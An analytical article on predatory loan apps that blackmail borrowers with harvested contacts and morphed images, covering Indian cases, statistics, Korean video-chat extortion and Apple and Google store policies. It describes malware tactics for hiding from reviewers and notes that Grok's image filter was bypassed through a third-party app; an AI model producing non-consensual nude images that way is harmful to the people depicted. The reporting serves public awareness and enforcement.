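According to Prabal, Li, the Hong Kong businessman, told a reporter posing as an investor that his company was among the three largest in India, did not comply with international law and paid no "local taxes". In response to the BBC's allegations, Li said that his companies obeyed all local laws. He denied profiting from predatory practices and said he no longer worked with Jialiang. What he told the reporter is probably more honest, since he did not know it would become public, though he was also making a sales pitch.

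Asan Loan, Takve and another company, Callflex, did not respond to the BBC. Majesty Legal Services and PaySense denied using illegal recovery tactics. Navi, a well-known lender founded by Sachin Bansal of the online retailer Flipkart, also denied using them. It said that its agents have no access to customers' contacts and that it acts strictly on any breach of its rules.

### Why borrowers put up with it

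The film focuses on people whom the abuse destroyed or nearly destroyed. Ramesh and colleagues interviewed a more ordinary group of 16 men and 13 women, mostly from the southern states of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. All had used instant loan apps from non-bank lenders between six months and two years earlier. Nineteen had low or lower-middle incomes, and all had lost a significant part of their income in the pandemic. The researchers found them through a recruitment agency and then through people they knew. The interviews were held by phone or video in four languages and lasted 55 minutes on average, and the researchers sorted the transcripts into themes.

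Many of these borrowers were grateful to the apps. Several were delighted to take part in the study because they could thank the loan companies. One would recommend the app to friends because it had helped in hard times, as a friend would. Almost all believed that borrowers must repay whatever the terms. Some considered default cheating, and one considered it a sin that Allah would punish.

Some interviewees felt this loyalty even after predatory lenders had harassed them over sums as small as ₹2,000, then about $27. The lenders called and texted repeatedly, threatened legal action, came to borrowers' homes and told their contacts about the debt. One lender sent a borrower's photo and personal details to friends and family over WhatsApp, saying the loan was unpaid. The borrower lost friends and a job, told nobody how bad it was, and at one point attempted suicide.

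Yet few of the participants criticised the platforms. "We cannot find fault with the app," said one, because it had helped when everyone else had refused. But the same person, talking about lightening a selfie to get past the app's face recognition, called the platforms "grand thieves" and borrowers "petty thieves". Another, who had been abused by a predatory lender, concluded that they should have thought harder about whether they could repay.

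Self-blame helps the lender because people who were ashamed of a bad experience were less likely to tell others or ask for help. Each may think of the abuse as a private failure when hundreds of others are getting the same messages. Ramesh and colleagues suggest anonymous online spaces where borrowers could compare experiences. That seems sensible, because much of the threat's power comes from the borrower's belief that nobody will take their side.

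The study can't show how common any of this is, because it has 29 participants and gives no count of how many suffered abuse. The first author also thought that participants might have answered differently because her name and dialect revealed her caste and class. Still, a sample of mostly satisfied customers is useful for studying tolerance of abuse, and its findings are harder to dismiss than those from people who had already gone to the police.

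### Why exposure beats a legal threat

Few small loans are worth a lawsuit, and an unlicensed lender that sued would have to identify itself in court and justify keeping a quarter of the money. Borrowers seem to know this. The borrowers Ramesh and colleagues interviewed had agreed to terms that allowed legal action and home visits, but they treated those terms as a formality. Some expected nothing worse than a slightly lower credit score if they didn't pay.

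Collectors can expose a borrower even without a valid claim to the money. Sending the messages takes a few minutes, and recipients don't ask for evidence or hear the borrower's side first. If the message contains a morphed image, there isn't even a true fact to dispute. Exposure also threatens the privacy that many borrowers were trying to protect when they chose an app. One interviewee said that if you borrow in the market, people will talk, but with an app "no one else will know."

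People don't always fear shame more than official penalties. The Vietnamese bank customers in Diep-Nguyen and Dang's experiment valued a clean credit record slightly more than a good image among people they knew. These customers had credit cards and a credit record to lose. Exposure is the stronger threat when the borrower has no such record or the lender can't damage it.

### One loan, 255 payments

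A complaint from Nanded, a city in the Indian state of Maharashtra, shows how far the demands can go after a borrower has repaid. Sharma's report in *Mumbai Crime* gives the police account as of September 2026, and its claims about the case are allegations.

In March 2025 a 23-year-old man who was short of money saw an advertisement for a loan app on Facebook and Instagram. He installed the app and applied for ₹60,000. It kept ₹10,000 as a fee and paid him ₹50,000. Within eight days he repaid the ₹60,000 with interest. The fee alone was 20% of what he received, or roughly 900% a year.

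A month later the app's representatives demanded another ₹60,000. The man refused and sent proof that he had paid. They had copied his photo gallery and contacts through the permissions he granted at installation, and they sent him obscene morphed images made from his photos. He paid ₹20,000. They then made similar images of his friends and relatives and kept threatening him from untraceable numbers.

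By 5 September 2026 he had made 255 payments totalling more than ₹56 lakh (very roughly $60,000), which used up his family's savings in several bank accounts. He had paid about 93 times the loan he applied for and 112 times the cash he received. The payments averaged about ₹22,000, close to the amount of the first, and he made one roughly every second day for 17 months.

On this account he owed nothing from the eighth day onwards, but the receipt that would have settled the matter in court didn't help him. The extortionists learned from his first payment that the threat worked, and about how much he could raise at once. He got nothing in return. A borrower can't check that an operator has deleted a photo, so paying can buy only a pause. Sharma mentions no image reaching anyone but the man himself. If none did, the threat kept its force, which it might have lost if his relatives had seen an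 image and believed him.

Police have registered a case, but no court has tested the story. The payments should be easier to confirm than the threats, because banks keep records of them. A smaller case suggests that the pattern isn't unique. Free Press Journal's *Gwalior Businessman Duped Of ₹8.91 Lakh Via Fake Loan Apps* reports that a businessman in Gwalior, central India, told police he had paid ₹8.91 lakh in 130 transfers, averaging about ₹6,900, after fake loan apps took his data. Newspapers pick such cases because the sums are startling, so neither shows what victims usually lose.

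### The people who never agreed

The Nanded man at least tapped "allow", but nobody asked the friends and relatives in the images for permission, because the permission box appears only on the phone of the person who installs the app. They had no loan to refuse or account to close, and they couldn't delete their numbers from the operator's server or even know that the numbers were there.

A borrower can consent to the use of their own data, but not on behalf of the people in their address book. Collecting those people's numbers isn't obviously wrong in itself, since people often pass on friends' numbers without asking, and messaging apps commonly read address books to find out who else uses them. But someone who gives a friend their number expects to hear from that friend, or perhaps from someone the friend has sent. They haven't agreed to take calls about the friend's debts, let alone to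 have a stranger use the number to frighten the friend.

A lender could ask the contacts directly for consent, but asking would reveal the loan. To get proper consent from 248 people, the average in Liao and colleagues' sample, it would have to tell all of them that the borrower wants money. Asking works only for a few references whom the borrower has named and is willing to tell.

The contact list sometimes belongs to someone other than the borrower. Some of Ramesh and colleagues' interviewees applied through another person's phone. One woman used her husband's because she guessed that the app would lend him more, given his higher pay and his credit cards. An app that harvests contacts then takes those of the phone's owner, so the lender may call people who hardly know the person who needed the money.

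Contacts can be harmed as badly as borrowers. In September 2026, police in Boduppal, near Hyderabad, opened a case against unknown people who had allegedly harassed a woman over a relative's loan and threatened her with morphed images of her young daughter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Loan App Harassment Case Filed In Boduppal* (2026). Press accounts differ on whether the loan was the relative's or the woman's own, but the daughter had no part in it.

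## Where is the abuse documented, and how reliable are the figures?

India has many figures on loan-app abuse, but they measure different things. SaveThem India, a non-profit that campaigns on cybercrime, counts the complaints it receives, and Al Jazeera's *The dark world of illegal loan apps in India* (2023) gives its totals. Newslaundry reports far fewer complaints to the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Police in Cyberabad, the district that covers Hyderabad's technology suburbs, count the criminal cases they open, according to Desai's *Cyberabad Cracks Down on Loan App Frauds* (2026). The home ministry counts blocked apps, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre Blocks 3,718 Fraudulent Apps, Saves ₹11,158 Crore From Cyber Fraud*.

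| Figure | What it counts | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 29,000 | Complaints to SaveThem India | 2020 | Al Jazeera |
| About 76,000 | Complaints to SaveThem India | 2021 | Al Jazeera |
| 46,359 | Complaints to SaveThem India | January to September 2023 | Al Jazeera |
| Over 2,500 | Complaints to the Reserve Bank about online lending apps | January 2020 to March 2021 | Newslaundry |
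| 661 | Criminal cases in Cyberabad over illegal loan apps and harassment by recovery agents | 2022 to June 2026 | Desai |
| 3,718 | Fraudulent apps of every kind that the government blocked | Up to 30 June 2026 | Free Press Journal |

SaveThem India received more than ten times as many complaints in 2020 as the Reserve Bank did in 15 months. Both figures could be right. The Reserve Bank's governor said in early 2023 that loan apps fell outside its remit, so victims of unlicensed apps had little reason to complain to it. SaveThem India exists to hear from such people, and its founder, Pravin Kalaiselvan, talks to the press, which probably brings in more of them. Its totals also count complaints rather than people, so someone who borrowed from 60 apps could add one complaint or 60. SaveThem India received about 6,300 complaints a month in 2021 and 5,200 a month in 2023.

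A survey by LocalCircles, an Indian online platform, points to a far bigger problem. Al Jazeera reports that 14% of respondents had used an instant loan app in the two years to June 2022, and that 54% had faced extortion or misuse of their data when the lender came to collect. The 54% must refer to the borrowers, since most of the others had no loan to collect, so the victims would be about one in 13 respondents. At that rate, India would have tens of millions of victims, which is hard to believe. People who answer online surveys are probably more likely than other Indians to use a loan app, and "misuse of data" could be as mild as an unwanted sales call.

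### From complaint to criminal case

In India, a criminal investigation normally begins when police register a first information report, or FIR. At least eight people told Newslaundry that loan apps had harassed them and that police had been slow even to take their complaints. Bharat Motwani, in Gujarat, said that agents had sent obscene morphed photos of him to 231 contacts and that he had blocked 2,321 phone numbers, but police did not register an FIR. A senior police official in Madhya Pradesh told Al Jazeera that many officers in cybercrime stations lacked basic knowledge of the internet.

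Even Bhumi Sinha, the Mumbai lawyer in the BBC film, was missing from the crime figures when Newslaundry wrote about her in 2022, because police had taken her complaint without registering an FIR. Accounts of her case also differ. Newslaundry reported that she borrowed ₹47,000 from one app, then used 60 apps in total and ended up ₹16 lakh (₹1.6 million) in debt. The BBC's written report, which the Consumers Federation of Kenya republished as *Inside the deadly instant loan app scam that blackmails with nudes*, said she borrowed the ₹47,000 from several apps, used 69 in total and owed about ₹20 lakh. The two accounts also attribute the fake nudes to different apps. With so many lenders, all hard to identify, she may not know who sent them. Both accounts give the same first sum and seven-day term, and both say the images reached people she knew, which is enough to trust the outline of her case.

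Few of the cases that police do open lead to charges. In Cyberabad, police had "disposed of" 478 of the 661 cases, were still investigating 165, and had filed 18 chargesheets, or formal accusations. These three numbers add up to 661, so the 478 cases (72%) appear to have ended without a charge. Police arrested 24 people and traced 45 suspects outside the state.

A senior officer in Maharashtra's cyber police said that tracking bank accounts and phone numbers had caught many scammers, according to the BBC's *India's loan scams leave victims scared for their lives*. But Nikkhil Jethwa, who founded a group that helps borrowers, told Al Jazeera that police catch very few. The Cyberabad figures fit Jethwa's view better.

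Of the 661 victims in Cyberabad's figures, 506 were men and 155 were women, and nearly half were between 26 and 35. The best-known stories, such as Sinha's, might lead readers to expect more women. Men may borrow from these apps more often, or women may be less willing to take a fake nude of themselves to the police, but the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

They also show cases falling from a peak of 246 in 2024 to 55 in roughly the first half of 2026. This may be because fewer people are falling victim, but it could also be because victims have given up on reporting to the police.

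### Counting apps that change their names

The home ministry's count of 3,718 blocked apps includes loan apps, but the ministry did not say how many. According to the same announcement, a reporting system has saved ₹11,158 crore across 32.8 lakh (3.28 million) complaints. That figure covers financial cybercrime in general and counts money kept from fraudsters, so it does not measure what loan-app victims lost.

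Official notices about loan apps name only a few at a time. According to The Week (2026), a notice of 30 March 2026 listed six apps and accused them of collecting contacts, photographs and details of Aadhaar, India's national identity number, and then harassing borrowers. The Week's *Quick loans, hidden trap* (2026) reports that the government asked Google to remove five apps in August, but Outlook Business counted six in what appears to be the same notice.

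Counting apps is a poor way to measure the abuse. Nandkishore Harikumar, a cybersecurity analyst, told Newslaundry that when his team reported an app, its operators renamed it and uploaded it again. When a banned app returns under a new name, the number of blocked apps rises but the abuse doesn't fall. One company can also run many apps, as the three clients of the Pune recovery firm ran 16 between them. Some names don't suggest a loan. One app in the March notice has a technical name that includes "ankganit", Hindi for arithmetic, and Free Press Journal's *I4C Orders Google To Remove 3 Malicious Loan Apps Over Data Theft* lists one called Money Score Monitor.

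Estimates of the number of apps vary with the method. The Reserve Bank of India identified 600 illegal lending apps in 2022. A cybersecurity expert told Al Jazeera in late 2023 that over 700 loan apps were operating in India, including legitimate ones. CloudSEK, a security company, tracked 55 fraudulent apps during two months of 2023.

Operators also copy the names of real companies. In June 2023, Shivani Rawat, a 23-year-old college receptionist in Delhi, applied for ₹4,000 through "Kreditbe", an app imitating the legitimate lender KreditBee. She never received the loan, but within a week callers were demanding ₹9,000. In August, her colleagues received manipulated explicit photos of her and her family, and her manager asked her to resign. Al Jazeera could not find anyone at "Kreditbe" to question.

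Her case is one of the clearest examples of an invented debt, but anyone tallying complaints by app name could easily count it against KreditBee. A real lender can also use the confusion to blame an impostor for what its own agents did.

### The 60 deaths

The best-known figure comes from the BBC, which reported in October 2023 that at least 60 people in India had killed themselves after loan apps harassed them. According to the BBC's description of its film, copied in Cosmonema's blog post *Inside India's deadly instant loan app scam* (2023), these deaths occurred in "the last three years".

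The BBC compiled the figure itself, but its written report does not explain how, so readers can't tell how much came from police files, families or newspapers. It reports that most of the dead were in their 20s and 30s, four were teenagers, and they included a firefighter and an award-winning musician. These details suggest that the BBC counted individual cases rather than estimating a total.

A year earlier, Kalaiselvan had told Newslaundry that "at least 64 people" had died in the past year alone, but that count seems to cover a longer period. Newslaundry includes in it Sai Aravind, a 23-year-old who died in November 2020, almost two years before the article. If all 64 had died within a year, the BBC's three-year total would be much too low. The two lists probably overlap a lot, so they shouldn't be added together, and neither does much to confirm the other.

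The BBC's total of 60 deaths over three years is probably too low. A Hyderabad police officer told Newslaundry that eight people in the state of Telangana had died by suicide in 2021, purportedly after harassment by loan apps. Telangana has under 3% of India's population, yet those eight deaths equal 13% of the BBC's three-year total. Loan apps may have hit the state unusually hard, but its police were also among the few who took such cases seriously, so they were more likely to notice the connection. The News Minute found at least five deaths across several states in two months of late 2020, a rate that would come to 90 over three years.

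A death connected to loan apps may not be recorded as such unless someone looks for the link. Kirni Mounika, a 24-year-old civil servant in Telangana, had not told her family about her loans. "We could have easily arranged the money," her father told the BBC. Police learned from her phone and bank statements that she had borrowed from 55 apps, starting with ₹10,000, and had repaid over ₹300,000.

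The figure may also overstate how many deaths the apps caused. People who died "after" harassment did not necessarily die because of it. Suicide seldom has a single cause, and people who borrow on these terms have often lost income or owe money elsewhere.

In 2023, Bhupendra Vishwakarma, a 35-year-old insurance worker in Bhopal, killed his two young sons before he and his wife took their own lives. A count of suicides would include only two of the four deaths. He left a note saying that loan apps had trapped him in debt, that recovery agents had tormented him for months, and that he was about to lose his job. He blamed the apps directly but also cited the debt and the job, and the harassment may have made both worse. He had gone to the city's cybercrime office and got no help. Police have since arrested five people.

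The debt itself is unlikely to explain some of the deaths. Aravind had borrowed only ₹3,000, around $40, 15 days before he died. Police said he was distressed by text messages sent to everyone in his contact list, which made obscene claims about him, his mother and his sister.

The 60 deaths are best understood as those that BBC journalists could connect to loan apps. The real number is probably higher, even if the apps were a minor factor in a few of the 60.

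Deaths also draw attention away from other harm. South First (2023), in an article on how a lack of data hampers action in India, observed that loan-app abuse gets widespread notice only when somebody dies. Job losses like Rawat's are rarely counted. South China Morning Post's *In India, string of suicides linked to digital loan sharks* opens with another borrower, V. Rajapandian, whose boss pushed him out of a heat treatment plant after he defaulted on an app loan.

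In some cases the harassment ends. A borrower in Odisha told Newslaundry that it stopped after he had paid back ₹3.5 lakh on the ₹1.3 lakh he borrowed. Agents had told his contacts that he was a rapist. His story is less dramatic than that of the man in Nanded who made 255 payments, but it may be more typical of ordinary victims.

### Outside India

ScamShield, the Singapore government's anti-scam service, reports losses of at least S$6 million on its *Loan Scams* page, citing the annual police brief for 2024. The scammer offers a cheap loan, then demands fees before paying it out. If the victim refuses or tries to cancel, the scammer threatens to expose compromising photos or harass the victim's contacts, using data that malware has taken from the phone.

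ScamShield does not separate this blackmail from loan scams that involve only a false promise and a fee, so its page does not show how much of the S$6 million came from blackmail. Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) covers all scams and cybercrime, so the fall in its title does not show whether loan blackmail fell.

Akanji and colleagues' audit allows a comparison of Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines, but it counts apps, so a country with a strict regulator could easily look worse than one with a lax one.

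Borrowers, their contacts and former agents in Kenya, the Philippines, Mexico and Colombia have described the harassment. Their accounts show that similar methods are used in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but not how common the harassment is in any country.

The BBC traced the business to at least 14 countries, though its written report gives no count of victims outside India. Li Xiang, the Hong Kong businessman, told its undercover reporters that he had loan apps in India, Mexico and Colombia, and over 3,000 staff in Pakistan, Bangladesh and India for "post-loan services". He was trying to impress investors, so he may have inflated the numbers.

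If even part of it is true, national statistics will divide a single scheme between countries, since one country's police may record the victims while another's arrest the callers. Kalaiselvan told Al Jazeera that most scammers in India already use virtual phone numbers from Bangladesh, Pakistan and Nepal, which makes it hard to tell where a call came from.

### Blackmail without a loan

A blackmailer needs a contact list and something shameful to send to it, and a loan is only one way to get them. In South Korea, criminals more often begin with a sexual video chat. Koreans call the crime "momcam phishing", from *mom*, the Korean word for body, and English versions of Korean news translate it as "bodycam phishing". (It has nothing to do with police cameras.)

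Asia Economy's *Never Click"…1 Billion Won 'Bodycam Phishing' Alert Overnight* describes a man in his 50s who entered an open chat room that a woman seemed to have set up. They exchanged sexual messages, and he sent a video of himself. He then received a link to a file he had to install to see her video, and the file copied his contacts. The blackmailer brought him into a new chat room and threatened to send his video to people he knew. He made over 30 transfers in one day, totalling about 100 million won (very roughly $75,000), and then went to the police. The sum in the English headline is 1 billion won, ten times the sum in the article, probably because of a translation error.

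Installing an app this way, from outside the official app store, is called sideloading. Zimperium's *The Dark Side of Romance* (2025) describes a large sideloading campaign that the security company named SarangTrap, after the Korean word for love. Its researchers found apps posing as dating, private file storage and car services on websites made to look like real brands or app stores.

The app first asks for an invitation code and sends it to the operators' server. It requests permissions only after the server accepts the code, so an automated scanner or an analyst who doesn't get past this step reaches only a harmless start screen. With permission, the app uploads the phone number, the full contact list and compressed copies of the owner's photos. Earlier versions also took text messages. Newer versions still contain the code for stealing texts but no longer request permission to read them.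 Zimperium thinks the operators were testing whether requesting fewer permissions would avoid alerting antivirus tools.

On iPhones, the operators used a configuration profile, a settings file that the owner installs by hand. Zimperium says the profile gave them access to contacts and photos. This matters because iPhone versions of loan apps are usually much less dangerous than Android ones.

Zimperium found more than 250 malware samples and 88 web domains, but gives no number of victims. More than 70 of the domains were distributing the apps, and more than 25 appeared in Google's search results. In its summary, Zimperium calls the samples "applications", but a sample is one version of a file, and several may belong to a single app. Its evidence of harm to victims is one man's account on a Korean blog. After a breakup, he installed what he thought was a dating app, got a link and a code from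 a fake profile, and then faced threats to send a recording to his family. Zimperium, which sells protection against such apps, calls this "not an isolated incident" and credits the campaign with "frightening effectiveness", but one blog post can't support either claim.

### What Korean police count, and what they miss

Police statistics show that the wider crime of video-chat blackmail is common. South Korean police recorded 1,824 victims in 2019, 2,583 in 2020 and 3,026 in 2021, according to Asia Economy. Jeon's *'Bodycam Phishing' Damage Amount Increased 8 Times in 5 Years* reports 1,193 cases in 2016, based on data released by a member of parliament. Asia Economy's *From Reading Rooms to Bodycam Phishing* cites a later police breakdown, in which this kind of blackmail made up 6.14% of online financial crime in 2023. If that share applies to the 27,000 cases in the headline, that is about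 1,650 cases for part of the year.

Losses grew faster than the number of cases, reaching 7.2 billion won in 2020, 8.3 times the 2016 figure. The average loss was around 2.8 million won per case (about $2,400), nearly four times the 2016 average. The man who paid 100 million won in a day lost about 36 times the 2020 average, so his loss was not typical. In Incheon, one suspect allegedly took 200 million won from 32 people through a chat app, about 6 million won each. Police made arrests in only about 20% of cases.

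The average may be too high, because people who lose little often don't go to the police. In a South Korean crime survey, only 27.2% of online fraud victims and 7.3% of online violence victims had reported the crime (최, 2026, *피해금액 적어서, 번거로워서… 온라인 사기 신고율 27% 불과*). According to the headline, fraud victims didn't report because their losses were small or reporting was a bother.

Video-chat blackmail resembles both fraud and online violence. If its victims reported it at the same rate as fraud, the 3,026 cases reported in 2021 would represent about 11,000 actual cases. At the rate for online violence, they would represent about 41,000. These estimates are rough because they apply survey averages from years later to a crime whose victims have their own reasons for not reporting it. Everyone in the survey who had reported online violence said that police acted, but the survey probably found very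 few such people.

Victims have to describe the video to a stranger to report this crime. Asia Economy's *Intelligent Bodycam Phishing... Nowadays Even Settlement Money Scams* reports that blackmailers have begun to target sexual minorities, who can also be outed if they are exposed. One such victim told police that others had suffered the same thing, and felt that the officers looked annoyed. Three days later police said they had transferred the case, and the victim heard nothing more. By then the video had reached people the victim knew.

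## How well do app stores keep abusive apps out?

Apple and Google now forbid nearly everything that the loan apps in the earlier cases did, including offering seven-day loans and copying contacts, but both companies have often removed abusive apps only after an outsider pointed them out. Google's rules, which it wrote in stages, matter more here because most of the harvesting happens on Android.

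### Limits on the loan

Google's first limits, from 2019, concern the length and price of the loan. *Financial Services*, Google's current store policy, bans personal loans that the borrower must repay in full within 60 days. In the United States, it also bans loans with an annual percentage rate (interest plus fees over a year) of 36% or more. The app's store page must state the shortest and longest repayment periods, the highest annual rate and an example of the total cost.

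Either limit would end the seven-day loan business if lenders obeyed it. Borrowing ₹7,500 for a week at 36% a year costs about ₹52. A lender that approves ₹10,000 and keeps a quarter as a fee hands over the same ₹7,500 but charges ₹2,500. However, Google's price cap applies only in the United States. Elsewhere, including in India and Kenya, lenders' prices only have to comply with local law.

The 60-day limit applies everywhere but is hard to check. Google can read the store page, but the developer writes it, and the real loan term may appear only when somebody applies. Akanji and colleagues stopped their tests at that point because they had no real borrowers. Google's reviewers face the same obstacle, though a company of that size could surely recruit some.

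Google's definition of a personal loan also leaves a gap, because it covers only one-off loans and excludes revolving credit, such as a credit card or credit line, which the customer can draw on again after repaying. A lender that relabelled its seven-day loans as a credit line would apparently escape the 60-day limit. Google treats wage advances as a separate category. The user receives part of a wage already earned and repays it on payday with a small fee, which Google puts at about $1 to $5 or 1–5% of the advance. If the repayment fails, the provider is not allowed to add interest or penalties.

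### Limits on the data

On 31 May 2023 Google began to bar loan apps from reading contacts and photos. Its list of barred permissions now includes the eight that Akanji and colleagues tested for. The rule also applies to loan calculators, loan guides, wage-advance apps, and apps that mainly steer people towards loans or credit lines. Otherwise, a harmless-looking loan calculator could collect its users' contacts and pass the users on to a lender.

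This ban should be the easiest to enforce. Every app uploaded to Google includes a manifest listing the permissions it requests, so a simple program could reject any app that requests a banned one. Yet 43% of the approved apps in the five-country audit broke the ban, and Google removed 93 apps only after the researchers reported them. The lenders were on public registers, so Google can hardly have mistaken their apps for something else. Either Google doesn't run such a check at upload, or it lets some apps through despite the result.

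The list omits text messages and the call log, which Akanji and colleagues see as a loophole. Google's written policy narrows the gap with separate rules on texts and call logs for all apps. Those rules generally reserve access for the owner's chosen texting or calling app, and any other app needs a use that Google accepts. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* sets the general standard that an app's core function must need the data.

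One use of call logs that Google has accepted is verifying an account by phone call, in which an app checks the log to confirm that the call reached the phone. Google will stop accepting this use on 27 January 2027. The change could matter for loan apps, because the SpyLoan developers ESET investigated gave nearly the same excuse for wanting call logs.

These rules have not kept abusive apps out either. Twenty-five approved lenders in the audit declared access to the call log, and the audit doesn't show whether Google had accepted their reasons. RapiPlata, the Colombian app, spent about five months in Google's store while uploading users' texts and call logs, which none of the accepted uses seems to cover.

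### The new contact picker

The Contacts Permissions policy, which Google (2026) announced on 15 April 2026, covers more than lending apps. Apps that don't need the whole address book will have to use a contact picker, which shares only the contacts the user selects. In its explanation for developers, Google (2026) reserves full address-book access for apps that "can't function without it".

The policy is not yet in force. Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* gives the original deadline of 28 October 2026, but the company has since moved it to 27 January 2027.

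It also covers only apps that target Android 17 or later. Developers declare which Android version their app targets, and the picker doesn't exist on older versions, so a developer who wants full address books can keep targeting Android 16 for now. Google regularly raises the minimum version that new apps in its store must target, so this gap should slowly close.

Google exempts private apps and those that companies use to manage employees' devices. Developers of other apps that want the full contact list must file a declaration that names the features involved and explains why the contact picker isn't enough. Google's list of expected uses includes address books, diallers, spam blockers, backup tools and apps that find a user's friends. Inviting a friend or choosing someone to send money to normally doesn't qualify.

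The policy changes little for apps that openly offer loans, because they lost access to contacts in 2023. It could do more against disguised ones. SpyLend posed as a money-management tool, which would struggle to justify reading a whole address book. But an operator can choose a better disguise from Google's own list, such as a spam blocker, which has a plausible reason to read every contact and the call log.

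Much will therefore depend on how closely Google examines the declarations. Help Net Security's *Google Play is changing how Android apps access your contacts and location* reports plans for automated checks that flag possible problems before a developer submits an app. These checks will help honest developers more than they hinder criminals, who will learn from them what to fix.

### Apple's rules

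In July 2023 Apple removed several loan apps from its Indian store after press reports about them. Its November 2025 guidelines bar loan apps from charging more than 36% a year, including fees, and from demanding full repayment within 60 days. Apple's price cap, unlike Google's, isn't limited to the United States.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) also come close to describing social-graph harassment in their rules on contacts. Developers may not build a database from a phone's contacts, and they may contact those people only when the user asks, one person at a time. Apps may not offer a "Select All" button. Developers should use a picker where possible, and they may not force people to consent to unnecessary access.

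Google mostly bans loan apps from accessing phone data, while Apple mostly bans them from misusing it. Misuse is much harder for a store to catch, because it happens in a call centre or on a lender's server, perhaps months after the review. The best protection for iPhone owners is a technical limit that stops ordinary apps from reading texts or call logs. iPhone apps can still request contacts and photos, so Apple relies on its guidelines to prevent misuse of those.

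Apple describes more thorough checks before approval than its removals of apps would suggest. It says that experts review every app and that it scans each one for malware. Developers must give reviewers full access, including a working login or an approved demonstration mode. But a demonstration is weak evidence of how a lender behaves, because the developer decides what it shows. RapiPlata got into both Apple's store and Google's.

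### Nudify tools as a test of both stores

App stores' enforcement is easier to judge for nudify tools than for loan apps, because outsiders can test nudify tools without borrowing money. Enforcement against nudify tools also matters directly for blackmail, because a store that offers a loan app may also offer a tool for making morphed images.

Google bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a joke. Apple banned "overtly sexual or pornographic material" more generally. In its January 2026 survey, *Broken Promises*, the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project still found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos, with 38 of them in both. Using AI-made pictures of fictional women, the researchers asked image and video generators to remove the clothes, and asked face-swap apps to put a clothed woman's face on a naked body.

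The apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue between them, but these totals are a poor measure of demand for fake nudes because many of the apps were general photo or video editors that people also used for harmless things. The group also counted apps that would produce only a bikini picture. Kindroid, one of the companies it later criticised, replied that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition". The difference matters to a blackmailer, though a fake bikini picture could still frighten a victim in a conservative family.

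Some apps had ineffective safeguards. AI Dress Up, from the Polish developer Bizo Mobile, blurred a nude image and warned that it had detected adult content, but users could reveal the image with a "tap to view" option. The developer admitted the fault and released an Android fix the day it replied to the researchers, so a working filter was feasible, though nobody had required one.

In April the Tech Transparency Project tested whether the stores were helping people find such apps. Its researchers used new accounts to search each store for seven terms, such as "nudify" and "deepnude", and tried the top ten results for each. *Dangerous by Design* reports that 18 of the 46 apps from Apple's store and 20 of the 49 from Google's could digitally undress a woman. Both stores also ran advertisements for such apps among the results and suggested searches that led to more. Less than three months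 earlier, each company had removed more than two dozen apps.

The same survey also shows why checking an app's name or description isn't enough. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would not undress women in its own app, but a Japanese developer's app that used Grok to make images, "Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat", did. The developer said he hadn't known Grok could produce such pictures. He tightened the settings and gave the app a blander name.

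Face-swap apps are especially relevant because they make the classic morphed image. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 of them by hand and found that 109 could make fake nudes of real people. Another 16 refused only some attempts, and the remaining 30 refused all of them. A recovery agent with a borrower's selfie could easily have found an app that worked.

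### What the companies removed, and when

| 2026 | Who reported the apps | Apple removed | Google removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project and CNBC | 28 (27 by the group's count) | 31 |
| April | Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg | 15 | 7 |
| November | AI Forensics and WIRED | 19 | Most of the linked apps, before WIRED asked |

In January and April, Apple and Google acted on apps that outsiders had reported to them. Tech Transparency Project asked both companies how such apps got through review. Apple declined to comment. Google's spokesperson, Dan Jackson, said that many of the apps were suspended and added, "When violations of our policies are reported to us, we investigate". Relying on outside reports is a weakness, since any employee could have searched the store for "nudify".

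Pressure from officials has also led to removals. In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight nudify apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Apple then took down several, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026).

Critics think money explains the delay. The Tech Transparency Project points out that the stores keep up to 30% of in-app purchases, including nudify subscriptions. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, cites a later figure from the same group, $3.9 billion in revenue. That total doesn't show the size of the nudify trade because it includes Grok, a general chatbot that the group had left out of its April count. Grok probably accounts for most of the increase.

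The commission argument also doesn't apply to loan apps. Lenders in the Indian cases collected repayments through payment companies and mule accounts, so the store took no share. Stores can still earn money from a loan app's advertising, but weak enforcement against lenders is probably due more to the cost of checking thousands of small companies in dozens of countries.

### Apps that change after approval

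Apple tightened its App Store guidelines on 16 October 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes two changes. Apps that carry users' content must now actively prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-made ones. A new rule, 2.5.19, targets apps that show reviewers one purpose and switch to another after approval. Developers of such apps risk losing their Apple accounts as well as the app.

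Sherman, a campaign director at the feminist group UltraViolet, calls this "the floor, not the ceiling" and notes that Apple already prohibited such apps. She is right about the switching, because the 2025 guidelines already banned hidden features and developers who tricked reviewers risked expulsion. The explicit duty to stop AI-made intimate images is a bigger change.

A network that came to light two weeks later shows how the switch works. The non-profit AI Forensics examined an app in Google's store that offered new hairstyles and outfits. People who installed it directly from the store got an ordinary photo editor, but people who arrived through an advertisement on Meta's platforms could get different screens, loaded from a website, that made sexual images. According to *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), a reviewer who opened the app in the normal way would see nothing wrong.

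The researchers used shared website settings to find 444 related app records, which include apps no longer on sale. On 11 September, only 27 were still in Google's store and 21 in Apple's. Apple told WIRED that the apps had complied at review and that the developers changed the web content afterwards. It removed 19 after WIRED supplied the web addresses. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, links the apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology.

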